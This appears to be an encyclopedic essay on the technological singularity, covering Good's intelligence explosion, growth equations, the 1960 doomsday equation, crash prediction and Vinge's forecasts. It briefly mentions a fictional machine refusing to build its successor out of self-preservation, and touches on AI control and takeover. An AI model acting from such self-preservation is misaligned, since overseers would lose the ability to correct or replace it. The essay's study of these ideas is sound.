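# The singularity in popular futurism and in forecasts of AI takeoff

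## Where the word came from and what it came to mean

The singularity, or technological singularity, is a hypothetical turning point at which technological change becomes so fast or so strange that human life cannot continue in its familiar form. Most versions of the idea centre on machines more intelligent than people, but beyond that, definitions differ. The reference page at LessWrong, an internet forum that often discusses advanced AI, gives meanings ranging from a period of rapid change to the creation of an intelligence greater than the human one.

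The word "singularity" came from mathematics. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge later used it for a limit to prediction. The inventor Ray Kurzweil attached it to a date, 2045, and in July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the world was already in the singularity. Researchers who forecast AI now mostly ask the narrower question of how long AI would take to get from one level of ability to another.

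### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value or stops behaving regularly. The function 1/x has one at x = 0. It equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but has no value at zero. As x shrinks toward zero, the curve climbs beside a vertical line, its asymptote, without meeting it. A function can also have a singularity where its value is finite, as the absolute value of x does at zero, where its graph has a corner and so no single slope. Some singularities come only from the way something is described. A traveller who walks north along the Greenwich meridian and over the pole jumps from longitude 0 to longitude 180 degrees in one step, although the ice at the pole is no different from the ice around it.

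The important kind of singularity for arguments about technology is the finite-time singularity, where a quantity in a model reaches infinity at a definite date. For example, suppose a bouncing ball loses the same fraction of its energy at every bounce. Each bounce is then shorter than the last by a fixed ratio, so the model fits infinitely many bounces into a few seconds. A real ball bounces only a finite number of times, but it does come to rest at about the moment when the model breaks down. The date in the equation can therefore mark a real event even when the infinity is an artefact of the model.

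Physicists use the word mainly in the study of gravity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) describes a spacetime singularity as a breakdown in the geometry of spacetime or in some other basic physical structure. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts such breakdowns, typically at the centres of black holes. On the most widely accepted criterion, a spacetime is singular if it contains a path that would end for an observer after a finite time on their own watch. Physicists have no fully satisfactory definition beyond that, and they disagree about what the prediction means. Many take it as a sign that general relativity's description fails there, while others hope for new physics.

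These meanings lead to quite different claims about history. A finite-time singularity implies a specific date. The physical singularity, at least as many people read it, is where a theory stops being useful, so applying the term to the future is a claim about the limits of forecasting.

### Ulam's obituary and Good's machine

The earliest well-known use of "singularity" to describe human history is in *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend. Von Neumann, a mathematician who did founding work on game theory and the theory of computing, had died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

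The sentence was already there, word for word, in the draft that Ulam (1957) sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer at the end of December. Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word of the article. Ulam gave no date for the conversation, and because he was paraphrasing, nobody can tell whether he or von Neumann chose the word "singularity". Just before this sentence, Ulam reports von Neumann's worry that civilisation might cease to value abstract science. The passage does not mention intelligent machines, even though von Neumann worked on a theory of automata in his last years.

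It is also unclear whether "essential singularity" was meant in its technical sense. In the theory of complex functions, the size of a function grows without bound near a pole, the ordinary kind of infinite singularity, but near an essential singularity the function has no limit, finite or infinite. Ulam and von Neumann both knew this, and the term would suit a future that nobody can extrapolate, but it could equally be a mathematician's figure of speech. Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), judged that von Neumann was still thinking of normal progress and not of superhuman intellect.

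Superhuman intellect came into the story separately, through the British statistician I. J. Good. In an IBM research lecture, Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, had already remarked that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought it might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. The full argument is the work of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It goes like this:

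1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones again. The result is an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

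The argument depends mostly on the third and fourth steps. A machine that designs better than any person may not be able to design something better than itself, and if each improvement is much harder to find than the last, the chain could slow down or stop. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but he did not estimate how the difficulty would grow. He also gave no rate, so his five steps are consistent with an explosion that takes a weekend or a century.

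Good made some guesses about how hard it would be to reach different levels of machine intelligence. B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, because people can make human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would not be economical, but thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money. Elsewhere in the essay, he guessed that most of the struggle would lie in reaching the intelligence of an ape. Together, these remarks suggest that the steps from ape to human to ultraintelligent machine would be fairly close in engineering effort, compared with the work of reaching the ape level. Good's guesses here concern cost and difficulty, not time.

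Good also discussed a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. He answered that the machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment. So the argument needs only a loop in which greater ability goes into producing still greater ability, whether or not one machine builds another. Later writers call this loop recursive self-improvement when AI repeatedly does some or all of the work of building better AI.

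Good's tone was much more hopeful than the word "explosion" suggests. He opens his essay by saying that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he expected to consist largely of an artificial neural network taught by positive and negative reinforcement. He valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative. Another economist had put Keynes's worth at no less than 100,000 million pounds. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. His essay doesn't use the word "singularity", which other people later connected with his explosion.

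### Three schools

By the 2000s these ideas had become mixed together. The most useful attempt to separate them is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI and founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He sorted talk of the singularity into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

The accelerating change school, whose best-known member is Kurzweil, argues that change speeds up because technology helps to produce more technology. On this view, people underestimate future change because they expect about as much as they have seen in their own lives. The strong version of the claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

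Yudkowsky calls Vinge's view the event horizon, after the boundary around a black hole from which no light escapes. On this view, human brains have produced all progress so far, and once technology improves on human intelligence, through AI or brain-computer interfaces, the future becomes different in kind and stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable, because nobody can foresee what a smarter mind will do without being at least as smart. Yudkowsky gives the example of IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. To know where it would move, a person would have to play at its level.

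The intelligence explosion is Good's idea, and Yudkowsky counted himself among its advocates. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The smarter minds need not be computers. People with brain-computer interfaces would probably use their increased intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces. In the strong version of the claim, Yudkowsky compared the loop to a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Progress would then run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and surge to superintelligence, meaning minds far beyond the best human ones, before physical limits stopped it. This progress need not follow a smooth exponential curve.

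The core claims are compatible. Technology speeds up and eventually produces minds smarter than ours, which make the world very strange and also work on making smarter minds. The strong claims, however, contradict each other. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. Someone who accepts the strong event horizon claim has to object that the forecaster is trying to outguess a superhuman mind. Someone who accepts the strong intelligence explosion claim has to object that the curve is too slow, because it assumes human engineers working at human speed. These two critics also contradict each other, since the second predicts a steep climb to physical limits in a period that the first considers impossible to predict.

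Yudkowsky's survey of the definitions is partisan but fair. He also credited Vinge with coining the word, but Ulam had already used it in his obituary of John von Neumann. Vinge made superhuman intelligence part of its meaning. Yudkowsky rejected some definitions altogether, including one once used by the Extropians, an early group of technological optimists. They defined the singularity as the moment when technological development is fastest, just before it starts to slow. Yudkowsky objected that this definition came with no argument attached. It also applies the word to a point where there need be no mathematical singularity, because a curve can pass smoothly through its steepest point.

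### Growth laws and takeoff

Whether a curve contains a singularity depends on how growth feeds back on itself, and one equation covers most of the cases:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the quantity that grows (population, computing power, the ability of AI systems), t is time, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p sets the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, kA^(p−1), which shows most clearly what p does.

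With p = 0 there is no feedback. A grows by the same amount every year, which is linear growth, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. With p = 1 the proportional rate is simply k, so A grows by a constant percentage and the doubling time never changes. This is exponential growth. It can become enormous, but it is finite at every date, and an exponential curve has no singularity in the mathematical sense anywhere along it. (Values of p between 0 and 1 give growth whose doublings lengthen, only less quickly than in the linear case.)

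Above p = 1 the percentage rate rises as A rises. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, in the fixed ratio 1/2^(p−1), and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, just as the bounces of the ball do. This is hyperbolic growth. From a starting level A₀, the model reaches infinity at

T = 1 / ((p − 1) k A₀^(p−1))

Doubly exponential growth does not fit the equation with a constant k, because its percentage growth rate rises exponentially over time, regardless of the level of A. Each doubling takes less time than the last, but the times don't shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total, so there is no date at which A becomes infinite.

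The table compares the four laws, each with a first doubling that takes ten years. The doubly exponential case uses a percentage growth rate that doubles every ten years, and the hyperbolic case uses p = 2.

| Growth law | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 10th | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (p = 0) | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | 80 years | 5,120 years | No |
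| Exponential (p = 1) | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years | No |
| Doubly exponential | 10 years | 5.8 years | 4.2 years | 3.2 years | 1.4 years | No |
| Hyperbolic (p = 2) | 10 years | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | About a week | Yes, in year 20 |

The bottom two rows are harder to tell apart in practice than they look. The two curves stay within half a percent of each other for the first ten years, but by year 20 the doubly exponential quantity has reached eight times its starting level and the hyperbolic one is infinite. Small changes in p also matter. With p = 1.1 and the same ten-year first doubling, the curve reaches infinity around year 149 instead of year 20, and with p = 1 it never does. An end date taken from a fitted curve therefore depends heavily on the choice of equation.

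Good's loop, in which AI builds better AI, can produce exponential or hyperbolic growth, depending on the generation time, which is the time one pass through the loop takes. If every generation doubles the ability of the last and takes equally long to build, growth is exponential. If every generation doubles ability but takes half as long to build as the one before, growth is hyperbolic with p = 2, and ability in the model becomes infinite at a finite date.

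AI forecasters are usually more interested in takeoff than in infinite growth. Takeoff is AI's rise from one stated level of ability to a much higher one, such as from matching human researchers to superintelligence. Takeoff speed is measured by how long this takes, which depends on which two levels the forecaster picks.

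## Two equations with an end date: world population and market crashes

The best-known date for a finite-time singularity in human affairs came from a model of population growth that did not involve machines. In "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in *Science* on 4 November 1960, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbolic curve to nearly two thousand years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity late in 2026. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist known for his work in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot worked with him in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois.

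### The doomsday equation

They began with a population that has unlimited food and no enemies. Its growth rate is births minus deaths per head, which they called its productivity. If productivity is constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually add that productivity falls as numbers rise, because crowded animals compete for food and make easier prey. The population then levels off, as fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes roughly do.

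Von Foerster and colleagues thought people might be different because they can communicate. They borrowed their argument from game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. Creatures that communicate poorly play a game against each other, in which one's gain is nearly always another's loss. Creatures that communicate well can form coalitions. If these grow large enough, the whole population acts like a single player whose opponent is nature. Each extra person then makes the coalition more capable, so productivity should rise with numbers. As evidence, they briefly noted that societies had become steadily more organised, cities had grown, and mass communication had spread.

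In the equation, productivity is proportional to N^(1/h), where N is the population and h is a number to estimate from the data. This makes the growth exponent p equal to 1 + 1/h, which is above 1 for any positive h. The assumption therefore guaranteed that the modeled population would become infinite at a finite date, and the fit could only determine when.

For the fit, they searched the literature for estimates of world population, threw out any that seemed to copy one another, and kept 24. The best curve was

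N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the date in years. The bracket is the time left, so the population is almost inversely proportional to the time left, and whenever the time left halves, the population roughly doubles. The growth exponent comes out at 2.01. The typical error was about 7%, and the margin on the end date was 5.5 years either way.

The table compares the equation, worked out for the start of each year, with modern estimates of the real population.

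| Year | Equation (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The fit excluded 1958, so the first row is a small test, and the equation passed. By the start of 2025, it was wrong by a factor of nearly twelve. According to the historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), the forecast looked remarkably accurate until about 1993, when the real population began to fall behind it.

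Some of that accuracy was luck. For three decades the world had more people than the equation predicted. According to Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), the growth rate peaked in 1970 at about 2.1% a year. The equation predicted only 1.7% for that year. Growth then slowed while the equation's curve kept getting steeper, and the actual and predicted populations happened to cross in the early 1990s, more than twenty years after the trend behind the equation had ended.

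The 5.5-year margin did not allow for this, because it measures only how far noisy data might shift the date if the equation is right. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have used the same equation and the evidence of his own time to date doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These shrinking errors also assume that the equation is right, so they are not evidence that the forecast was closing in on the truth.

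### What the authors meant by it

The decimal .87 does fall in mid-November, but a fit with a margin of years can't identify a day. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the exact date was a joke. The paper has other jokes. Run backwards, the equation puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, and the authors remarked that not even astronomers in their wildest speculations had made the universe that old.

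The joke was meant to provoke an argument about birth control. In 1960, pessimists feared that population would outrun food, while optimists trusted technology to keep up. Von Foerster and colleagues mockingly sided with the optimists. Population had stayed close to the curve through several technological revolutions, so people had apparently always found ways to feed themselves. They concluded that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. It would mean cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family, and they expected it to be extraordinarily difficult to set up.

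Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher, once discussed the paper with von Foerster. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls that the aim was partly to show how hopeless it is to model people as if their behaviour were fixed, and partly to urge humanity to curb population growth before finite resources did. Rocha also takes the larger lesson to be that complex systems regulate themselves, so forecasts from past data fail. That lesson is harder to find in von Foerster's paper, which calls for deliberate control and doesn't promise that growth will regulate itself.

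Yet something like the peoplo-stat did emerge, without a single authority in charge. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to Mapping Ignorance, close to the cut proposed in the paper. The population is still growing, but its percentage growth rate has been falling for half a century.

Newspapers in 1960 took the date fairly literally, as in Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960). In 2026, most of the coverage treated it as a curiosity. In January, Cyprus Mail's *All the usual culprits prophesying disaster with AI putting its oar in* (2026) listed it alongside an asteroid and Nostradamus. In August, Nikitas (2026) told Greek readers in *Doomsday 13 Νοεμβρίου 2026* that the equation was a provocative warning, not a prophecy. Hart (2026) reports in *News just in* that, the day before the supposed end, the BBC asked a mathematician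 to discuss it on the radio. Gibbs's headline on the day was that the scientists "got it all wrong", although her article explains the joke and the margin of error.

In *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, Shendruk (2026) included this date in a collection of about 280 doomsday predictions with specific dates, which she doubts is complete. She notes that today's most prominent warnings rarely give dates and are instead expressed as risks and probabilities.

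### The broken loop and how AI might mend it

Cohen's explanation for the failure is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. To see why that one omission mattered so much, it helps to have the mechanism spelled out, and the 1960 paper left it vague. The economist Michael Kremer supplied one in 1993, in a model that Johansen and Sornette set out. It has three assumptions:

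1. Knowledge grows in proportion to the number of people, since more people have more ideas, and in proportion to the knowledge that already exists.
2. Economic output rises with knowledge and with the number of workers.
3. Output per person stays at subsistence level. Whenever new knowledge raises output, the population grows until people are as poor as before.

Together, these make the population's growth rate proportional to the population itself. The growth exponent is then exactly 2, almost the same as the doomsday equation's 2.01. Using estimates that go back to a million years B.C., Kremer found that growth rates had risen roughly in line with population. There is also some evidence that does not depend on fitting a curve. While Afro-Eurasia, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania were cut off from each other, technology advanced faster in the regions with more people.

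The third assumption stopped holding in the twentieth century. As families became richer, they had fewer children, so the extra output from new knowledge made people better off instead of more numerous.

In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *1960*, an essay on Slate Star Codex, that AI could make economic growth accelerate again. He labelled the essay very speculative and credited most of its good ideas to a conversation with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. For most of history, he argued, more wealth meant more food, which supported more children and so produced more thinkers. Around 1960 wealth stopped producing more thinkers this way, and growth stopped accelerating. With AI, money could buy computers to run AI researchers, whose discoveries would raise output, and the extra output would buy more computers. Growth would become hyperbolic again until some other bottleneck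 stopped it.

This loop requires only that AI can do research and that money can buy more AI. The machines need not be much cleverer than people, unlike those in Good's intelligence explosion. The loop could also run much faster than the old one, because a baby takes more than twenty years to become a researcher, while a company can build a data centre in a year or two.

All this assumes that AI can replace researchers almost completely. If some of the work still needs people, adding more AI helps less and less. New discoveries may also get harder to make, which would lower the growth exponent, perhaps to 1 or below. We can't settle either point from the population record, because every researcher in that period was human. The record does make hyperbolic growth look less outlandish, since something close to it seems to have gone on for a very long time. It also shows that the feedback loop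 can fail at a step nobody was watching.

### A change of regime around 2052

Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, repeated the exercise forty years later with more data. They used United Nations population estimates from the year 0 to 1998, estimates of world economic output for the same period, and six stock market indices, including a version of the Dow Jones index of American shares that goes back to 1790. All had grown faster than exponentially.

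It was much harder to get a date from them. Simple hyperbolic curves that ended in 2030, 2040 or 2050 all fitted the population data tolerably well. With the end date left free, the best fits were 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow and 2067 for the Standard & Poor's index. Johansen and Sornette acknowledged that very different curves could fit almost equally well. To narrow the range, they added waves to the curve, which gives the log-periodic power law:

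y(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^β + C(t_c − t)^β cos(ω ln(t_c − t) + φ)

- **y(t)** is the quantity at time t, such as the population or the logarithm of a share index.
- **t_c** is the critical time, or end date, so t_c − t is the time left.
- **A** is a constant level.
- **B(t_c − t)^β** is the trend. If β is negative, this term goes to infinity at the end date. If β is between 0 and 1, it shrinks to zero, and y arrives at the finite level A with its slope going to infinity.
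- **C(t_c − t)^β** sets the height of the waves, which changes along with the trend.
- **cos(ω ln(t_c − t) + φ)** makes the waves. They follow the logarithm of the time left, so they come faster and faster as the end date approaches. The number ω sets how quickly they bunch up, and φ shifts them earlier or later.

The time left before the end date shrinks by a fixed factor, e^(2π/ω), from one peak to the next. In the population fit, ω was about 6.3, so the factor was about 2.7. If one peak came 300 years before the end date, the next three would come about 111, 41 and 15 years before it.

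The waves cut the typical error to about a quarter of the simple curve's, though three extra adjustable numbers were bound to reduce it. The best fit now gave an end date of 2056. Johansen and Sornette tested this date by dropping or adding a few data points at either end, and seven of their eight versions of the data gave dates within 2052 ± 10. The exception was the version that stopped at 1970, so a forecaster who used the method in 1970 would not have found this date. The original data also allowed a second solution, in 2079, which falls outside that range.

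A more elaborate formula fitted to the Dow gave 2053. The close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the authors had discarded most of their fits to the Dow. In those fits, some values fell outside the range they considered reasonable, which they based largely on earlier crashes.

They did have a reason to expect population and the economy to share an end date. Suppose the growth of knowledge depends on existing knowledge to the power a and on capital to the power b, and that knowledge in turn speeds up the growth of capital. Knowledge alone reaches infinity at a finite date only if a is above 1. When knowledge and capital feed each other, a + b above 1 is enough for both to reach infinity at the same date, even if neither would alone.

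Johansen and Sornette took the end date to mark an abrupt change of regime, as when a liquid turns into a gas. They did not expect anything to become infinite, since an infinite population is impossible on a finite Earth. One of their examples is a coin spun on a table, which behaves much like the bouncing ball. Friction rounds off the infinity in the equations, but the coin still stops quite suddenly. On this reading, the fall in population growth after 1970 is the same kind of rounding-off. It began about 80 years before the end date, or 4% of the two thousand years of data, and Johansen and Sornette concluded that humanity might already be in the transition.

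The slowdown that proved the doomsday equation wrong is therefore compatible with their theory, but the theory is very hard to refute because faster growth can be taken as a sign that the change is approaching and slower growth as a sign that it has begun. The new regime might be a severe recession, a balance with nature, a society that values knowledge above goods, or a fresh burst of growth as people settle other planets. This range is so wide that it is difficult to think of an outcome in 2052 that would fall outside it.

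The Dow forecast was easier to check. The curve put the index at 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and at 100,000 in 2026, though the authors advised taking these figures with a "hand-full of salt". The Dow first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and began 2026 at about 48,000. The first forecast was only slightly early, but the second was more than double the index's level at the start of that year because the Dow, like population, had not kept up with the steepening curve.

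### Cracks, earthquakes and crashes

Much of the confidence in these waves came from engineering. *Predictability of catastrophic events* (Sornette, 2002) applies related mathematics to a rocket's pressure tank, a geological fault and a stock market. Each has many parts that affect their neighbours, and small local events can build up into a sudden failure of the whole.

A composite tank first develops small, isolated cracks as the load rises. The cracks multiply, grow and start to merge, and at a critical density they form the main fracture. As failure approaches, the release of energy accelerates following a power law, with oscillations around the trend. Uneven materials show more warning signs before they break than a perfect crystal, which can break with almost none.

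Sornette and the company Aérospatiale tested the method on about 50 tanks for the European Ariane rockets. They recorded the sounds of cracking as the load increased, stopped 20% short of the breaking stress, and could estimate that stress to within a few percent. The manufacturer added the method to its routine checks. These tests are by far the theory's best result, but conditions were favourable, because engineers can control the load and break many similar tanks to learn which patterns of sound precede failure.

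Nobody can do that with a geological fault. Sornette reports that smaller earthquakes became more frequent or energetic before every large one on the San Andreas fault system since 1950, and that random catalogues of earthquakes would rarely show such a pattern. But the researchers already knew when and where each large earthquake had struck, and they searched around it for the region where the build-up was clearest. A forecaster wouldn't know the time or place in advance, and Sornette urges extreme caution about using the method for prediction.

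Progress since then has been slow. *Unified failure model for landslides, rockbursts, glaciers, and volcanoes* (2025) reports that power laws are widely used to predict when such failures will happen, but that only a limited number of catastrophic events have been predicted successfully. One difficulty is that rock, soil and ice tend to fail in bursts separated by shorter and shorter pauses, instead of speeding up smoothly. Log-periodic waves attempt to describe that pattern.

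In markets, the parts are traders who copy the people they know. Usually their opinions differ, and buyers and sellers roughly balance. As imitation spreads, more traders agree, and if they all decide to sell at once, prices collapse. Sornette points out that a crash therefore comes from order, contrary to the popular picture of it as chaos. Investors who stay in the market want a higher return as the danger of a crash grows, so the price climbs faster. The price in the formula stays finite, and t_c is the most probable time for the bubble to end. On this theory, the years of build-up cause the crash, and the news that sets it off hardly matters.

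Sornette reports that the pattern came before the crashes of 1929 and 1987, and cites tests on more than 20 crashes. A search for the pattern also turned up a 12% fall over two weeks in May 1962 that he had not known about. But most of this evidence starts from crashes that had already happened. It shows that the pattern often comes before a crash, but doesn't tell investors how often the pattern appears without a crash following, which they would need to know to use it.

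Forecasts published in advance have had mixed results. In 2002 Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou expected American shares to start falling steeply around the start of 2003 and to keep falling into the first half of 2004. Instead, the S&P 500 rose by about a quarter in 2003. In July 2009 Sornette and other colleagues gave 17 to 27 July as the most likely time for a bubble in Shanghai shares to burst. The index peaked on 4 August, eight days after that window, and lost more than a fifth of its value by the end of the month.

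The most damaging criticism concerns the end date. *Assessing Catastrophes—Dragon‐Kings, Black, and Gray Swans—for Science‐Policy* cites work by Daniel Brée, Damien Challet and Pier Paolo Peirano on the problems of fitting log-periodic curves to noisy data. They found that the fit is very sensitive to some combinations of parameters but barely sensitive to t_c, the predicted crash date. A forecaster can move that date quite far without making the fit much worse, so the published time windows are probably too narrow. In reply, Vladimir Filimonov and Sornette rewrote the formula so that the computer has fewer parameters to search over. This makes the calculation more stable, but it can't add information that the prices don't contain.

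Many economists have a more basic objection, that crashes can't be predicted. *The Asian Correction Can Be Quantitatively Forecasted Using a Statistical Model* (2016) acknowledges that financial economists largely blame crises on outside shocks and so consider them unpredictable, but it attributes this view to the limits of the models they choose. Yet if a crash were predictable, traders would sell before it came, which would change its date. Sornette answers that most traders have not yet learned to recognize the warning signs in prices. He accepts that once they do, and act on them, the usual theory of efficient markets would hold again.

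## Vernor Vinge's singularity: a limit to prediction

Vernor Vinge's singularity is the point past which people can no longer foresee events, because minds more intelligent than theirs have taken over the work of changing the world. It is not based on an equation, and nothing in it becomes infinite. Vinge knew of the mathematical approach, and in 2005 he listed Johansen and Sornette's paper among his references, commenting that they had come upon strangeness in the near future from a very different direction.

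Vinge first used the term in 1982, on a panel at an AI conference at Carnegie Mellon University. The earliest printed example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction is from his opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a turning point as hard to see into as the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. As evidence, he cited the experience of his fellow science-fiction writers. When they tried to extrapolate realistically to an age of star travel, they found that superhuman minds would come first, and they could not imagine what came next. To set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, an author needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

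This is weak evidence about the future. A novelist has to invent what a character thinks and says, which is hard if the character is cleverer than the novelist, but a forecaster needs much less detail.

### The argument of 1993

Vinge made the full case at a symposium sponsored by NASA in March 1993, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He named four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might appear:

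- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a superhuman mind.
- The link between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge grouped the networks and the interfaces together as intelligence amplification, or IA. He thought IA would very likely be a much easier route than AI, because the hardest problems in building a human mind are already solved in humans. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

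Having several routes made Vinge more confident that one of them would work. But that helps only if the routes can fail separately, and the first three, like his date, depended largely on faster hardware. At a 1992 workshop, most participants accepted an estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons did far more computing than was generally assumed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion.

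Vinge forecast superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. These years nearly match the workshop's range for hardware alone. Yet he also expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, and to arrive only once hardware was well past the power of the brain, which made the early part of his range unlikely.

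Vinge argued that "our models must be discarded" once something other than people does the inventing, because any forecast of technology relies on some idea of how people invent things and how long it takes them. He compared how quickly different creatures solve problems. Animals mostly adapt by natural selection, which tries out each change in the real world. People can imagine the results of a change first, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would speed progress up again, and that progress would include even more intelligent machines.

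Vinge's limit to prediction requires more than fast minds, as he partly recognised. He distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a different quality. At a million times normal speed, a weakly superhuman mind would do a year's thinking in about half a minute. But Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running at high speed would reach any human insight, even after the equivalent of a thousand years. Fast human-like physicists might make several centuries of discoveries in a few weeks, which would be bewildering to live through, but human physicists could eventually catch up by studying their work.

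Vinge also described the signs he expected before the singularity. Automation would replace higher and higher levels of work, until there was true technological unemployment. Radical ideas would become commonplace faster. He thought that new ideas had taken decades to reach the wider culture when he began writing. By 1993 they seemed to take eighteen months, although he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. The singularity would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it, who might think they were only "tweaking some parameters".

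Vinge thought that if the singularity was not coming, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips. The world would have very powerful computers, but they would never become conscious. People would probably call this a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

### The forecast in late 2026

Vinge's "within thirty years" ended in March 2023 without a superhuman intelligence, but his wider window runs to the end of 2030. In notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2010) kept to those dates and described creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". No AI meets that demanding standard as of December 2026, with four years left. However, AI systems have proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take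 a skilled programmer a day or more. Vinge's 1993 guess is impressively close, given that he based it largely on a hardware trend.

Vinge was wrong to expect that enhancing people would be an easier route to superhuman intelligence than building AI. The systems closest to that threshold are AI programs, not people with improved brains or computer links. In 1993 he proposed letting teams of a human and a computer enter chess tournaments, to see how much the partnership could add. Such teams did well for some years, but the best chess programs now gain little from a human partner.

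Unemployment is the one symptom that economists can measure, and the evidence is mixed. In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The title of their paper nevertheless begins *No Widespread Displacement*. Vinge specified in his 1998 replies to critics that he meant persistent unemployment, "not just job slots moving to new sectors". The gap among young workers could be the start of either.

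Vinge also made his best prediction in those replies. He would bet against the singularity if programmers kept building large systems by conventional, deterministic engineering. If they turned to non-deterministic, biological methods, the singularity was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. Artificial neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of programming step by step, took over much of AI research from about 2012. Their makers now have to find out by experiment what a new one can do. This shift is stronger evidence than the other symptoms because Vinge said in advance what would count against the singularity, whereas automation and fast-moving ideas would accompany almost any technological boom.

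Vinge called the opposite result Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law. Under this rule, the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so every tenfold improvement in hardware adds the same fixed amount. Exponential progress in chips would then produce only linear progress in what computers can do. Vinge admitted that he had not defined "effectiveness", which makes the rule hard to test. In 2005 he suggested some practical signs that it holds, such as large software projects failing and demand for hardware falling behind Moore's law. Demand has instead been strong, with AI companies buying enormous quantities of chips. But developers often have to multiply their computing power several times for each further step in ability, so something like the Counterpoint may hold even while progress is fast.

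Vinge expected the idea of a singularity to become commonplace as the event approached. This has plainly happened, with Altman announcing that the singularity has begun. But this is evidence about what people discuss, and they can discuss an event for a long time without it happening.

### Soft and hard takeoff

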